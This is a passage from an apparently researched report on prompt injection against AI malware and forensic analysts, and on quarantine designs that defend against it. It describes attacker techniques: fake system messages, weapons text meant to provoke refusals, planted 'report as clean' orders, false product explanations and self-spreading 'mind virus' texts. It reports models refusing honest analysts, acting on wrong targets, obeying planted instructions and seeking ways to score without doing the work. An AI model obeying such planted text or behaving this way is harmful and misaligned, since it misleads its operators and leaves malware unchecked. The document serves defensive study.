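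The other, Hades, used text about weapons, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. The malicious file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material about nuclear and biological weapons. According to an analysis quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, some scanners give the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. The model might then refuse the task, become confused or settle on a verdict before it reaches the malware.

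According to the security company ESET, researchers at StepSecurity found that the same broader campaign also used a direct instruction, a prompt telling any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. ESET also describes a package from another incident that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in at once) before it reached the malicious code.

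### macOS.Gaslight

In June 2026, SentinelLABS analyzed Mac malware that can steal browser data and stored passwords and lets its operator run commands remotely. The researchers named it macOS.Gaslight and were highly confident that it belonged to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea.

The program contains 3.5 kilobytes of fabricated system messages, 38 in total. Its author surrounded them with markers like those an analysis tool might use to separate a sample from the operator's instructions. A model could therefore conclude that the sample had ended and that the messages came from the tool.

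Most of the messages report technical problems, such as expired credentials, low memory, a full disk and operations that keep failing. Others warn of security flaws. The messages are meant to make the session look unreliable, so that the model aborts the analysis, cuts it short or refuses to continue.

SentinelLABS reports no measured success rate for these messages. Gaslight is good evidence that a capable attacker expected AI analysts and had thought about how those analysts' tools format text, but it doesn't show that the messages work.

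### Cases from the second half of 2026

In September 2026, ESET described a simpler attempt, which it called GuardBreaker. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script, hoping that an AI scanner would refuse to read further. The group used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine, to install a program that downloads more malware.

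By then Cisco Talos had collected 84 samples from four malware families with text meant to influence automated analysis. Some contained only a simple comment. Others used text designed to trick specific models, a technique that *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) calls "template spraying". A family called MANTLEMAZE combined such text with a way to disable a computer's security software.

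In Talos's tests, the most effective of these techniques influenced the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35 percent of runs. That figure doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed, but a 35 percent success rate would be worthwhile for an attacker who only has to add a few lines of text.

Malware of this kind still seems rare in real attacks. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples that involved AI in any way, including malware that only imitated an AI company's brand. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the endpoint security product of Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests and files submitted by researchers.

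### False verdicts, refusals and fake failures

The three aims leave the operator with different results.

| Attacker's aim | What the operator receives | How the malware could get through |
|---|---|---|
| False verdict | A complete report saying that the file is harmless | The operator believes the report |
| Refusal | A message declining the task | The system skips the file |
| Loss of confidence in the session | An error or a partial report | The operator blames the equipment and moves on |

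A false verdict is the most useful result for an attacker because nobody has a reason to look again. It is also the hardest to get with a direct order, since the model has to abandon its task and then produce a convincing report. Refusals and fake failures only require the model to stop, but the operator can see that the analysis is incomplete and investigate.

Fake failures may be harder to recognize than refusals because real equipment does run out of memory. If the operator tries again, the same file may cause the same failure. The operator can check the machine's records to see whether memory really ran out, or give the model a harmless file to see whether the failure stops. As with Olympic Destroyer's forged header, the best check is to compare the claim with something the attacker would find harder to fake.

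### How refusal training helps an attacker

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for help with nuclear weapons. This is useful when the request comes from the user. But a malware author may put such a request in a file so that a model analyzing the file will refuse to continue. A model that can't tell whose request it is reading may refuse in both cases.

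Evidence on how well this works is limited. *Acoda* (2026) describes a small pilot test with two older coding models, DS-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B. The researchers inserted text about a security flaw, with an instruction not to analyze the code, into ten samples and asked each model about every sample three times. Each model refused in some, but fewer than half, of its 30 answers.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much better in the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026). Inert text, including legal threats and strings about weapons of mass destruction, did not mislead it in any of seven tests. It identified the text as unused code or prompt injection.

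However, Claude and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each refused all three times when the code contained readable functions that worked like malware. Claude Opus also refused all five times to work on code that had misleading names but no malware when the request described the work as a security task. It never refused without that description. These samples are very small, but they suggest that a model may refuse an honest analyst even if nobody has tried to provoke a refusal.

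Bianco (2026) argues in *Sorry, I can’t help with that* that security teams should set the limits on their AI analysts themselves. The companies that sell the models currently decide what the models will refuse, and a refusal can slow or halt an investigation while an attack continues. Bianco would let an organization adapt these limits to its own work and, with proper authorization, lift some of them temporarily. This would probably reduce unnecessary refusals, but it wouldn't stop a false report of a full disk from misleading a model. A model with fewer limits would also be more dangerous if misused.

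### Treating a failed analysis as a finding

ESET advises that a lack of output should trigger further checks. A refusal may be evidence that a file is malicious, because ordinary software rarely contains requests for help with weapons. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 files are malicious, and that the model refuses to analyze 20 of those and 10 of the harmless ones. Two-thirds of the refused files would then be malicious, compared with 1 percent of all the files, so a system that skipped refused files would skip the group more likely to be malicious.

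The safest rule is to hold a file until someone completes the analysis by other means. The operator should also record where the model stopped, since the text just before that point may have caused it to stop.

Attackers can exploit this rule because every held file takes up an analyst's time. ESET warns that attackers may deliberately push AI systems into situations that require human review in order to gain time. Someone could send hundreds of files that all cause refusals and hide one important sample among them. Automatic tools that don't use a language model can help by sorting the held files before a person sees them.

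### False explanations

Choi, Jung and colleagues tested a subtler attack in *ALIBI* (2026). They added text to malicious Windows programs, presenting each one as part of a legitimate security product and giving innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The text contained no instructions to the model, did not alter the programs' code, and left all the suspicious evidence visible.

Choi and colleagues began with 50 malicious programs, 35 of which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified as malicious. They then added the false explanation to those 35 and showed the altered programs to three models.

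| Model | Called harmless | Called suspicious or gave no verdict | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Gemini obeyed none of the researchers' direct commands to call the files harmless. It had apparently learned to resist commands in a file, but it still accepted the file's description of what it was. This is manipulation in the ordinary sense, since the model did its assigned task but reached a false conclusion by relying on bad reasons that looked good.

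The results for the other two models are less clear. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro had apparently rated nine of its 25 as only suspicious before anyone altered them, so the false explanation can't have caused those ratings. The explanation did make GPT and Claude less confident in some verdicts that stayed the same. Even a downgrade from malicious to suspicious can help an attacker if analysts handle the most serious alerts first.

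The explanation also has to fit what the program does. Gemini called only 16 of 40 altered Linux programs harmless, partly because many were built to take over internet-connected devices, which a security product would have little reason to do.

In another run on the 35 Windows programs, Choi and colleagues told Gemini that attackers control the text and names in a file and that it should verify any information they give about the file. The number of malicious programs it called harmless fell from 29 to 15, which is still too many. Every program in this test was malicious, so the result doesn't show how many harmless programs the warning would make Gemini call malicious.

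### One planted claim counted several times

Analysts usually trust a conclusion more if several tools support it. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows how one piece of planted text can make several tools appear to support the same conclusion. Suppose a program contains an unused line of text suggesting that the program steals passwords. One tool lists the line among the program's text, another shows it in the reconstructed code, and a third includes it in a summary. An AI analyst may count these as three pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same line.

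Santos-Grueiro tested this on 16 specially written programs, using three real analysis tools and two language models. The models drafted reports that included a false claim, and an automatic rule decided whether each claim had enough support. The rule accepted the false claim in all 32 reports when it counted each tool's output separately. When it grouped outputs from the same source, it rejected all 32 false claims and still accepted all 32 true claims used for comparison.

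The rule needs a reliable record of where each output came from, and it can't detect a connection that nobody recorded. But it doesn't depend on the model noticing the deception, and it guards against the kind of double counting that Thompson warned about in court.

In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro planted text in 20 programs to encourage two models to propose an unsafe action. The models proposed one in 35 of 40 cases, and never with clean versions of the same programs. When the system presented the sample's text strictly as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, they still proposed one in 15 cases. A check outside the model blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests. The programs were harmless imitations of malware, so the test is better evidence about these defenses than about how often real malware would succeed.

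### Defenses and their limits

The most common advice, which both Fetterman and SentinelLABS give, is to treat a sample's text as evidence and never as instructions. This addresses direct orders and fake system messages. It helps much less against a false explanation, which contains no instructions and can mislead the model because the model treats it as evidence. Choi and colleagues recommend that other software check such claims first. For example, a program can verify a file's digital signature and give the model the result separately from whatever the file says about who made it.

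Planted text must be readable by a model to influence it, so defenders can also search for that text and treat a match as a reason to investigate. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that Cisco Talos has released for this. One of its filters searches information already extracted from files for text addressed to AI analysts, so nobody has to download or run the malware.

Attackers can reword their text to avoid such filters. Santos-Grueiro cites earlier work in which researchers got past both a trained classifier and a filter that matched fixed patterns. A false product description is even harder to filter, because legitimate software contains product descriptions too.

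YARA rules search for known patterns in a file, and other conventional tools measure how random its data looks or record what it does in a sandbox. None of them interpret prose, so a weapons request in a comment doesn't make them refuse. But they often miss new malware. A month after someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, none of the site's static scanners detected it. Apple's security software did, but only by the file's exact hash, which the author could easily change.

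Text written for a language model can also affect conventional tools by accident. Windows Defender detected 39 of Choi and colleagues' 50 original Windows programs, but it missed 10 of them after the researchers added the false explanation, because the additions changed features of the file that Defender's rules relied on.

ESET recommends that no single model have sole authority to declare a file safe. In Choi and colleagues' test, a rule that cleared a file only if all three models called it harmless would have stopped all 35 malicious programs. The rule would also send more harmless files to human analysts, and an attacker could try to write text that misleads all three models.

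SentinelLABS goes further and advises operators to be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. The text then couldn't influence the model, but the model would have to assess the file using only other tools' measurements, and would miss any clues in the text itself.

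## Language models that read hostile text in quarantine

A language model has to read hostile text to report on it, but a different model can send the emails, run the commands or release the files. Several recent designs divide the work this way and restrict what the reading model can pass on. These designs don't depend on recognizing an attack. This is an advantage because filters that only try to detect injected text generally fail once attackers adapt.

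### One model reads and another acts

Simon Willison, a programmer, first described this division of labor in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). He wanted an AI assistant that could handle email. The danger was that a stranger could send a message telling the assistant to delete everything in the inbox.

In Willison's design, a privileged model takes requests from the user and has tools, such as the ability to send email. A quarantined model reads anything an outsider might have written. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that hostile text could take control of it at any time. Ordinary software, called the controller, carries material between the two. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

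1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller shows the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model never receives the email or the summary, so it can't follow instructions in either. But the user does see the summary, and Willison warned that it could still trick people. For example, it might contain encoded private data and a promise that anyone who pastes the data into a certain website will see a funny picture of a monkey.

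Willison allowed one exception to the rule that nothing the quarantined model writes may reach the privileged model. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. The low-bandwidth oracle works similarly.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets hostile text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

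A system with only one model could instead give up its tools when it starts reading hostile text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to work out when this has to happen. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email, looks up a secret, and then gives up its tool for sending messages. An instruction in the email could make it send the secret before it gives up the tool. The agent has to give up the tool before it opens the email, not just before it looks up the secret, because it may already have other private data in its memory.

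Dongol proved that an injection can't make an agent leak anything it wouldn't have leaked anyway if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool the injection could misuse. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction triggers only one tool use.

### Tracking where data came from

Two years after Willison's proposal, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in it and published an improved system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly and leaves the quarantined model to find the address. But an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes,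 so the quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it. If the program extracts an address from an email, the address inherits the email's untrusted status.

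The interpreter checks these tags against a set of policies before it uses a tool. One policy might let the assistant fetch email at any time but send email only to a trusted address. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and people asked for approval too often start approving everything. Even experts make such mistakes when tired. Willison mentions that security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

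Tags would help an analyst see which claims in a report came from the artifact's own text. They are less useful for deciding what to let through. Almost everything an analyst learns about a suspect file comes from that file, so a policy that blocked all untrusted data would block the whole report.

### Answers that cannot hold an instruction

Some tasks require the privileged model to use information from a hostile text. It can't fix a software bug, for instance, without any information from the bug report. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extended Willison's exception for fixed categories to cover such tasks. They let the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, truth values and choices from a fixed list, but never free text. They reason that an instruction needs words, and none of these answers can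 contain words that the designer hasn't approved.

This depends on keeping the answers short. A long list of numbers could encode a message, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. A single number with no maximum could also, in principle, encode any text if it were large enough. The receiving model would still have to decode the message and act on it, but setting a maximum removes the possibility.

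Tests of the method covered three tasks. A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. A scheduling agent received a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails. A bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the numbers of the files and lines to look at.

| Task | Success rate, unprotected | Success rate, typed answers | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, typed answers |
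|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Restricting the quarantined model to typed answers, such as numbers or categories, doesn't reduce an agent's performance when a few numbers capture what matters, as they do for meeting times. Bug reports contain explanations that don't fit into categories, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs without those explanations.

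The bug-fixing agent also had an advantage over a malware analyst, because once it knew which lines to look at, it could read a clean copy of the code and judge for itself. In a suspect file, the code at those lines is hostile too.

### Untrusted Content Masking

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) applied typed answers to AI agents that use websites. A web page mixes the owner's menus and buttons with reviews, comments and advertisements that other people wrote. Before the agent sees the page, their system replaces the content from other people with labeled placeholders, such as "merchant-name:3". The agent can still see the layout and click on things.

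If the agent needs information about the hidden content, it sends the quarantined model the placeholder's label, a question and the required answer type. The answer can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date or an option from a list. For example, the question might be whether the name on an account is Michael, and the answer might be "true". The quarantined model writes at least one sentence of reasoning before it answers, but the software withholds the reasoning and forwards the answer only if it has the right type.

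The agent has to set a minimum and maximum for every number. It can offer at most ten options in a list and ask at most five questions about each hidden element during a task. Its instructions also forbid it from extracting a name letter by letter, because that would let free text through in pieces.

These rules limit the number of questions more strictly than the number of bits. Five yes or no answers about an element carry at most 5 bits, and five choices among ten options carry about 17. But a date with a four-digit year has about 3.65 million possible values, so five dates could carry about 109 bits. A page may also have hundreds of hidden elements, each with its own question limit. A strict output limit would have to apply to the whole task.

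#### What the guarantee covers

Nikolić and colleagues guarantee that hidden text can't give the agent new instructions. The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers, as long as they have the right type, but it doesn't cover whether the answers are true.

The guarantee also requires an honest website owner, correct labels on everything that outsiders wrote, and a site without security flaws that would let hidden text escape. Nikolić and colleagues expect owners to supply the labels, but they tested whether a language model could do so from the page's structure, with all the text removed. The model found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about 7 percent of the groups on Booking.com and about 10 percent on GitLab, a site for software projects.

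Labeling is much easier when the entire artifact is suspect. An analyst examining a malware sample can hide all of it and doesn't need to trust its author.

#### Security and usefulness

To measure usefulness, the researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and gave three AI models 100 tasks on them. The models completed about as many tasks with content hidden as with it visible. Hiding content raised costs by 5 to 84 percent, although about 15 percent of the tasks became cheaper, apparently because the models had less clutter to look through.

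The agents also did well on most of the 41 kinds of GitLab task. They failed when the answer had to be free text, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. They solved these tasks too when the quarantined model could return text and a person approved each answer. But that person then reads text that may be manipulative, and the protection depends on their judgment.

For the security test, Nikolić and colleagues planted malicious instructions in GitLab's bug reports. The instructions told the agent, for example, to delete a project or give an attacker access to it.

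| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 8% |
| Hidden content with typed answers | 0% |
| The same, with one element wrongly labeled as trusted | 6% |

The test used only 12 kinds of attack, and the uncertainty ranges of the three nonzero results overlap. The zero result is more convincing because it follows from the design, but the last row shows that one wrong label removes the guarantee.

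### False answers of the right type

An attacker who can't give the agent instructions can still give it false information. Nikolić and colleagues looked for such attacks by assuming the attacker could choose any answer of the right type. In one case, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague called Marko to a project named "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it goes down the list, asks the quarantined model whether each one is "dotfiles", and stops at the first yes. If the attacker's project comes first and its name tricks the quarantined model into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project.

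The agent could catch this by asking about every project before acting, since two yes answers would suggest tampering. Using a fresh reader for each item also helps. Willison describes a map-reduce arrangement in which an agent looking for this month's invoices has a separate reader for each file, and each reader returns only true or false. A malicious file can then corrupt the answer about itself but not the answers about other files. This works well for reviews written by many different people but does little for a malware sample, because one author wrote all the text in it.

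False answers are a bigger problem when a plan has many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it writes a plan in advance for everything that might appear there. The quarantined model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and each answer selects the next branch. The system kept up to 57 percent of the leading models' performance.

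Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent's planned click then opens the advertisement, which takes the agent to a malicious site. They call this branch steering. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code doesn't reliably expose the attack, because an attacker can fake both.

Separating the two models gives almost no protection against false answers by itself. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report that, on the tasks ordinary agents could also attempt, branch steering attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against a standard agent and 89.5 percent against a system that only separated the models.

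Before any model reads the hostile content, their own system, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may use and which values it may enter. If a critical value, such as an account number, isn't in the user's request or another approved source, COBRA asks the user for it. None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded, and it kept 97 percent of the simpler system's success rate on tasks without an attack.

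Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it led to an action outside the limits, so a false answer that led to the wrong permitted action didn't count. This definition is reasonable for a bank transfer, where the limits can rule out harmful payments, but it wouldn't help with a malware verdict, because both "malicious" and "harmless" have to be permitted answers.

### The false-bit problem

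Suppose a quarantined model reads a suspect program and answers twenty yes-or-no questions about it. The first nineteen are about particular features, such as whether the program deletes files or contacts a server. The last is whether the program is malicious.

The twenty answers carry at most 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. The fabricated system messages in macOS.Gaslight take up about 28,000 bits, so the answers could not carry them to the model that receives the answers. Even if the file's author controlled every answer, 20 bits would be far too few for detailed instructions.

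But the file's author needs to change only one bit of the output to get the file released. If the quarantined model outputs "no" when the last answer should be "yes", the verdict changes from "malicious" to "harmless". An output limit stops the file from taking control of the model that receives the answers, but the verdict can still be wrong.

Using all the answers offers some protection. The operator could treat the file as malicious if the model finds at least three of the nineteen features, whatever its last answer is. This would catch cases where the model described the file correctly but gave the wrong conclusion. It would fail if a false story about the whole file misled the model, since the story could affect every answer.

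In a realistic example, Choi and colleagues added false explanations to malware, which misled Gemini about most of the programs. If Gemini had been limited to reporting one word about each program, the operator would have received the same false verdicts without the reasons, which a careful person might have checked.

The operator can reduce this problem by asking for answers that ordinary software can check, such as the number of the line where a program contacts a server, rather than just whether it contacts one. The operator can also follow ESET's advice not to clear a file based on one model's verdict alone, which would make a false verdict of "harmless" much less damaging.

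The questions shouldn't contain secrets. As Dongol points out, a corrupted answer can depend on anything in the question. If the operator includes a password in the question and an attacker can later see the answers, or actions that depend on them, the attacker could learn the password bit by bit.

### TraceScope

Zhang, Reber and colleagues (2026) divided the work differently in *TraceScope*. Their system investigates links that may lead to phishing pages. These pages often look harmless until a visitor solves a puzzle or clicks a button, and some show automated scanners a different page. Someone therefore has to visit the page and interact with it.

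One AI agent, TracePilot, plays the victim. It has a made-up name, address and payment card, and it follows the page's instructions in a disposable browser. The system records the screen, the network traffic and the agent's actions. A second agent, TraceSleuth, works only from the recording and never visits the page. The recording turns an interactive artifact into a fixed one, which other analysts can examine again after the page has disappeared.

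TraceSleuth checks, one at a time, for up to 14 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It has to cite specific evidence for each finding, which is more useful than a bare yes or no because a person can check the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues compared TraceScope with three older tools that judge a page from a single snapshot. The table includes one of them, PhishVLM. Precision is the share of a tool's phishing verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of phishing pages that the tool caught.

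| Test | Phishing pages | Harmless pages | TraceScope's precision | TraceScope's recall | PhishVLM's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from public lists | 241 | 467 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Two-week trial with security analysts | 46 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

TraceScope did much better than the older tools but still missed 16 of the 46 phishing pages in the trial. Its lead over PhishVLM was partly due to access, since 18 of the trial's 71 pages blocked the simple automated browser that the older tools used. On the 53 pages that every tool could open, TraceScope's recall was 0.68 and PhishVLM's was 0.12.

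Pages behind puzzles remained difficult for TraceScope, which caught only 2 of 12 in one group. TracePilot read a minus sign as a plus in one case and answered "7 + 7" with "77" in another. Each page typically cost about 24 cents, compared with an estimated $1.33 for two minutes of a human analyst's time.

Separating the visitor from the judge protects the judge from hostile code, and the page can't change its behavior in response to the judge's questions. But TraceSleuth still reads text that the attacker wrote. In their main evaluation, Zhang and colleagues don't report how it handles pages written to mislead an AI judge.

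TraceSleuth describes its evidence in free text, and another model uses its findings to write the final report. An injection could pass from one model to the other this way. TraceSleuth also gives each technique one of three verdicts and one of three levels of confidence. If only the verdicts and confidence levels left quarantine, the output for 14 techniques would carry at most about 44 bits. A person could still look up the evidence when needed, under stricter rules.

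### Discarding the reader's memory

A quarantined model that keeps notes could carry an artifact's influence into the next case. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies how ideas spread between AI agents and defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an agent pass it on to others.

In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers instructed one of them to promote a belief, such as deep concern for whales or the superiority of AI over humans. Some groups abandoned their work. In one run, the agents started writing software to translate whale sounds.

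The experiment most relevant to a quarantine used a chain of agents. Two agents exchanged messages, and then the system wiped their conversation. Each agent kept its files, including SOUL.md, which the system loaded into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. If the second agent had saved the idea from the conversation in its files, it then met a third agent, and so on.

The researchers used a language model to rewrite the most successful texts repeatedly until they spread well. The texts often included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word. Some got agents to take harmful actions, such as deleting files from a user's home directory, and spread at a fairly steady rate from one agent to the next. Some texts that promoted beliefs kept most of their original message for ten steps, but in many others the message weakened.

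The idea survived mainly through SOUL.md, the file that became part of the agent's instructions. Agents with the text in that file infected their next partner 55 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for agents that had saved it only in other files. When agents in the second group failed, it was usually because they didn't try to pass it on.

Susceptibility varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop texts to overcome it. Some of the warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the text.

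Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They had to develop the texts deliberately, and the same method failed when agents communicated through posts on a simulated social network. They also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

Still, the chain experiment is a good reason to discard everything a quarantined model has written once it finishes with an artifact. Wiping the conversation isn't enough if the model can read its old notes in the next session. The safest approach is to restore the model from a clean copy after each artifact, as sandbox operators do with a virtual machine.

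A reader without memory can't notice that today's sample resembles last week's. The operator can partly make up for this by having ordinary software store and compare the hashes and typed answers from each case. An unusual phrase that appears in two samples would probably still go unnoticed unless the operator gave both to the same reader and accepted that one might influence its judgment of the other.

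## How to test a quarantine against persuasion

Researchers have tested wardens, output limits and separate reading models on different tasks, with different attackers and different definitions of failure, so the results can't show whether a warden protects an analyst better than a separate reading model does. A single experiment could compare the main options on the same artifacts, using mostly methods from earlier studies.

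### Existing tests with planted evidence

In several recent tests, researchers planted misleading evidence for AI systems to find. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, put plain-text notes on disk images and had a small language model examine the images with ordinary forensic software. One note described two photographs of rhinoceroses as pictures of triceratopses, and the model reported that there were no rhinoceros pictures. Another contained an instruction to contact a web address before reporting, which could alert a suspect. The model considered that the note might be an attack but contacted the address anyway.

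Each demonstration was a single run to show that the attack was possible. Breitinger and his colleagues did not study human examiners, and they call for a proper benchmark. They also cite an experiment in which planting comments that the code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight AI code reviewers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested hostile text in the logs that security teams give to AI systems. Summarizing was the most vulnerable task, and none of the four defenses eliminated the risk.

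Tests of human examiners have usually measured how often they make mistakes when nobody has prepared the evidence to fool them. Sunde and Dror changed only the background information. Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022), in *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Examiners*, gave volunteers mock hard-drive and phone cases. The hard-drive case had 24 questions, according to Forensic Resources.

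### What to measure

A quarantine can fail by producing wrong verdicts, letting analysts act outside the protocol, leaving them with changed beliefs, or blocking useful information.

Researchers should count wrong verdicts in both directions, because an analyst who calls every file malicious will never clear a malicious one. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* treats a fingerprint examiner's work as a signal detection problem. This approach separates the ability to tell two categories apart from the amount of evidence someone requires before choosing one. The usual measure of that ability is

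d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of malicious files that the analyst calls malicious and F is the share of harmless files that the analyst calls malicious. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The figures below are invented.

| Quarantine | Malicious files called malicious | Harmless files called malicious | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Makes analysts more suspicious of everything | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
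| Helps analysts tell files apart | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |

Both quarantines catch the same share of malicious files, but only the last one improves the analysts' judgment.

Testers also need a rule for hedged answers. Breitinger and colleagues counted an error as a successful attack unless the model gave a warning specific enough to lead a human examiner to the mistake. A vague remark that the evidence might be unreliable was not enough.

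Testers should directly record actions outside the protocol, such as connecting an isolated machine to a network or writing to an address found in the file, instead of relying on the analyst's report. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) recorded the actions of AI systems that respond to simulated break-ins by isolating computers and blocking websites. All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against at least one wrong target in 45 to 82.5 percent of runs. Grading only whether they found the threat would have made them look much safer.

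OpenSec detects the influence of planted text by checking whether an action uses a detail, such as a website's name, that appeared only in that text. A quarantine test could put a unique detail in each artifact and search for it in everything the analyst does and writes.

Noticing manipulation is different from resisting it, so a test should measure both. *AI Watchdog* (2026) showed each participant 28 messages from an assistant, ten of them scripted to manipulate, and separately recorded which messages people flagged and whether they chose the option the assistant was pushing. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), defenders planted false secrets for an AI hacking agent called ARTEX. In its reports on ten runs, ARTEX called at least one item a decoy or trap, but in five of those reports it still presented a planted value as genuine.

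An analyst may reach the right verdict and still come away believing something false. To test for this, testers can ask the analyst about the false claims planted in the test artifact before the work, right afterwards and some weeks later, and compare the answers with those of people who never saw the claims. They should also ask whether the analyst would relax the rules for the next artifact. With an AI analyst, they can start a new session with the notes the quarantine allows it to keep and check whether the claims reappear.

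To measure lost information, researchers can list the true facts in each artifact beforehand and count how many reach the person who has to act on them. Sunde and Dror did something similar with their 11 traces. The results should also include time and cost.

### Artifacts in pairs

The test should use pairs of artifacts for which the true answer is known. The two versions in a pair are identical except that one, the poisoned version, contains material meant to sway the analyst. Each analyst sees only one version of any pair.

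The error rate on the clean version shows how hard the artifact is to judge without manipulation. Suppose analysts with no quarantine misjudge 10 percent of clean artifacts and 65 percent of poisoned ones, while those in a quarantine misjudge 15 and 30 percent. The planted material then adds 55 percentage points of error without the quarantine and 15 with it. The quarantine prevents most of the manipulation but makes analysts slightly worse at judging clean artifacts.

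The clean version needs neutral text of about the same length and style, since analysts could otherwise learn that any file with a long comment is a trick. The planted material should sometimes argue that a malicious file is harmless and sometimes that a harmless file is malicious. In a few pairs it should argue for the true answer, which would show whether the quarantine also blocks good arguments, as the single-line answers did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

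### Making fresh artifacts

Analysts, particularly AI systems, may recognize artifacts built from public material. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, which tests how well AI agents can work out what a compiled program does and avoids this problem by using private programs. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the 19 programs and the tools to protect and grade them. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code, and four are imitation malware that behaves maliciously without doing real harm.

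A smaller experiment showed why the programs had to be both new and large. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, each tried eight builds of each of three compression programs. Both solved every build of a new program with about 1,100 lines and every build of a well-known program with about 200 changed lines. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven builds of the program that was both new and large, and GPT-5.5 solved three.

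SRE-Bench varies difficulty by compiling its programs in different ways and applying up to 44 kinds of protection against analysis. The result is 262 variants, each with six automatically graded tasks. Protection lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 but barely affected the stronger GPT-6 Astra. A persuasion test could vary difficulty in the same way to find out whether analysts rely more on claims written in a file when its code is hard to read.

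Spence and colleagues also had AI agents look for ways to score without doing the work. In one early build, an agent found the name of a hidden feature in the program's readable text. The team removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. Anyone testing a quarantine should run the same kind of audit to make sure the two versions in each pair differ only in the planted material.

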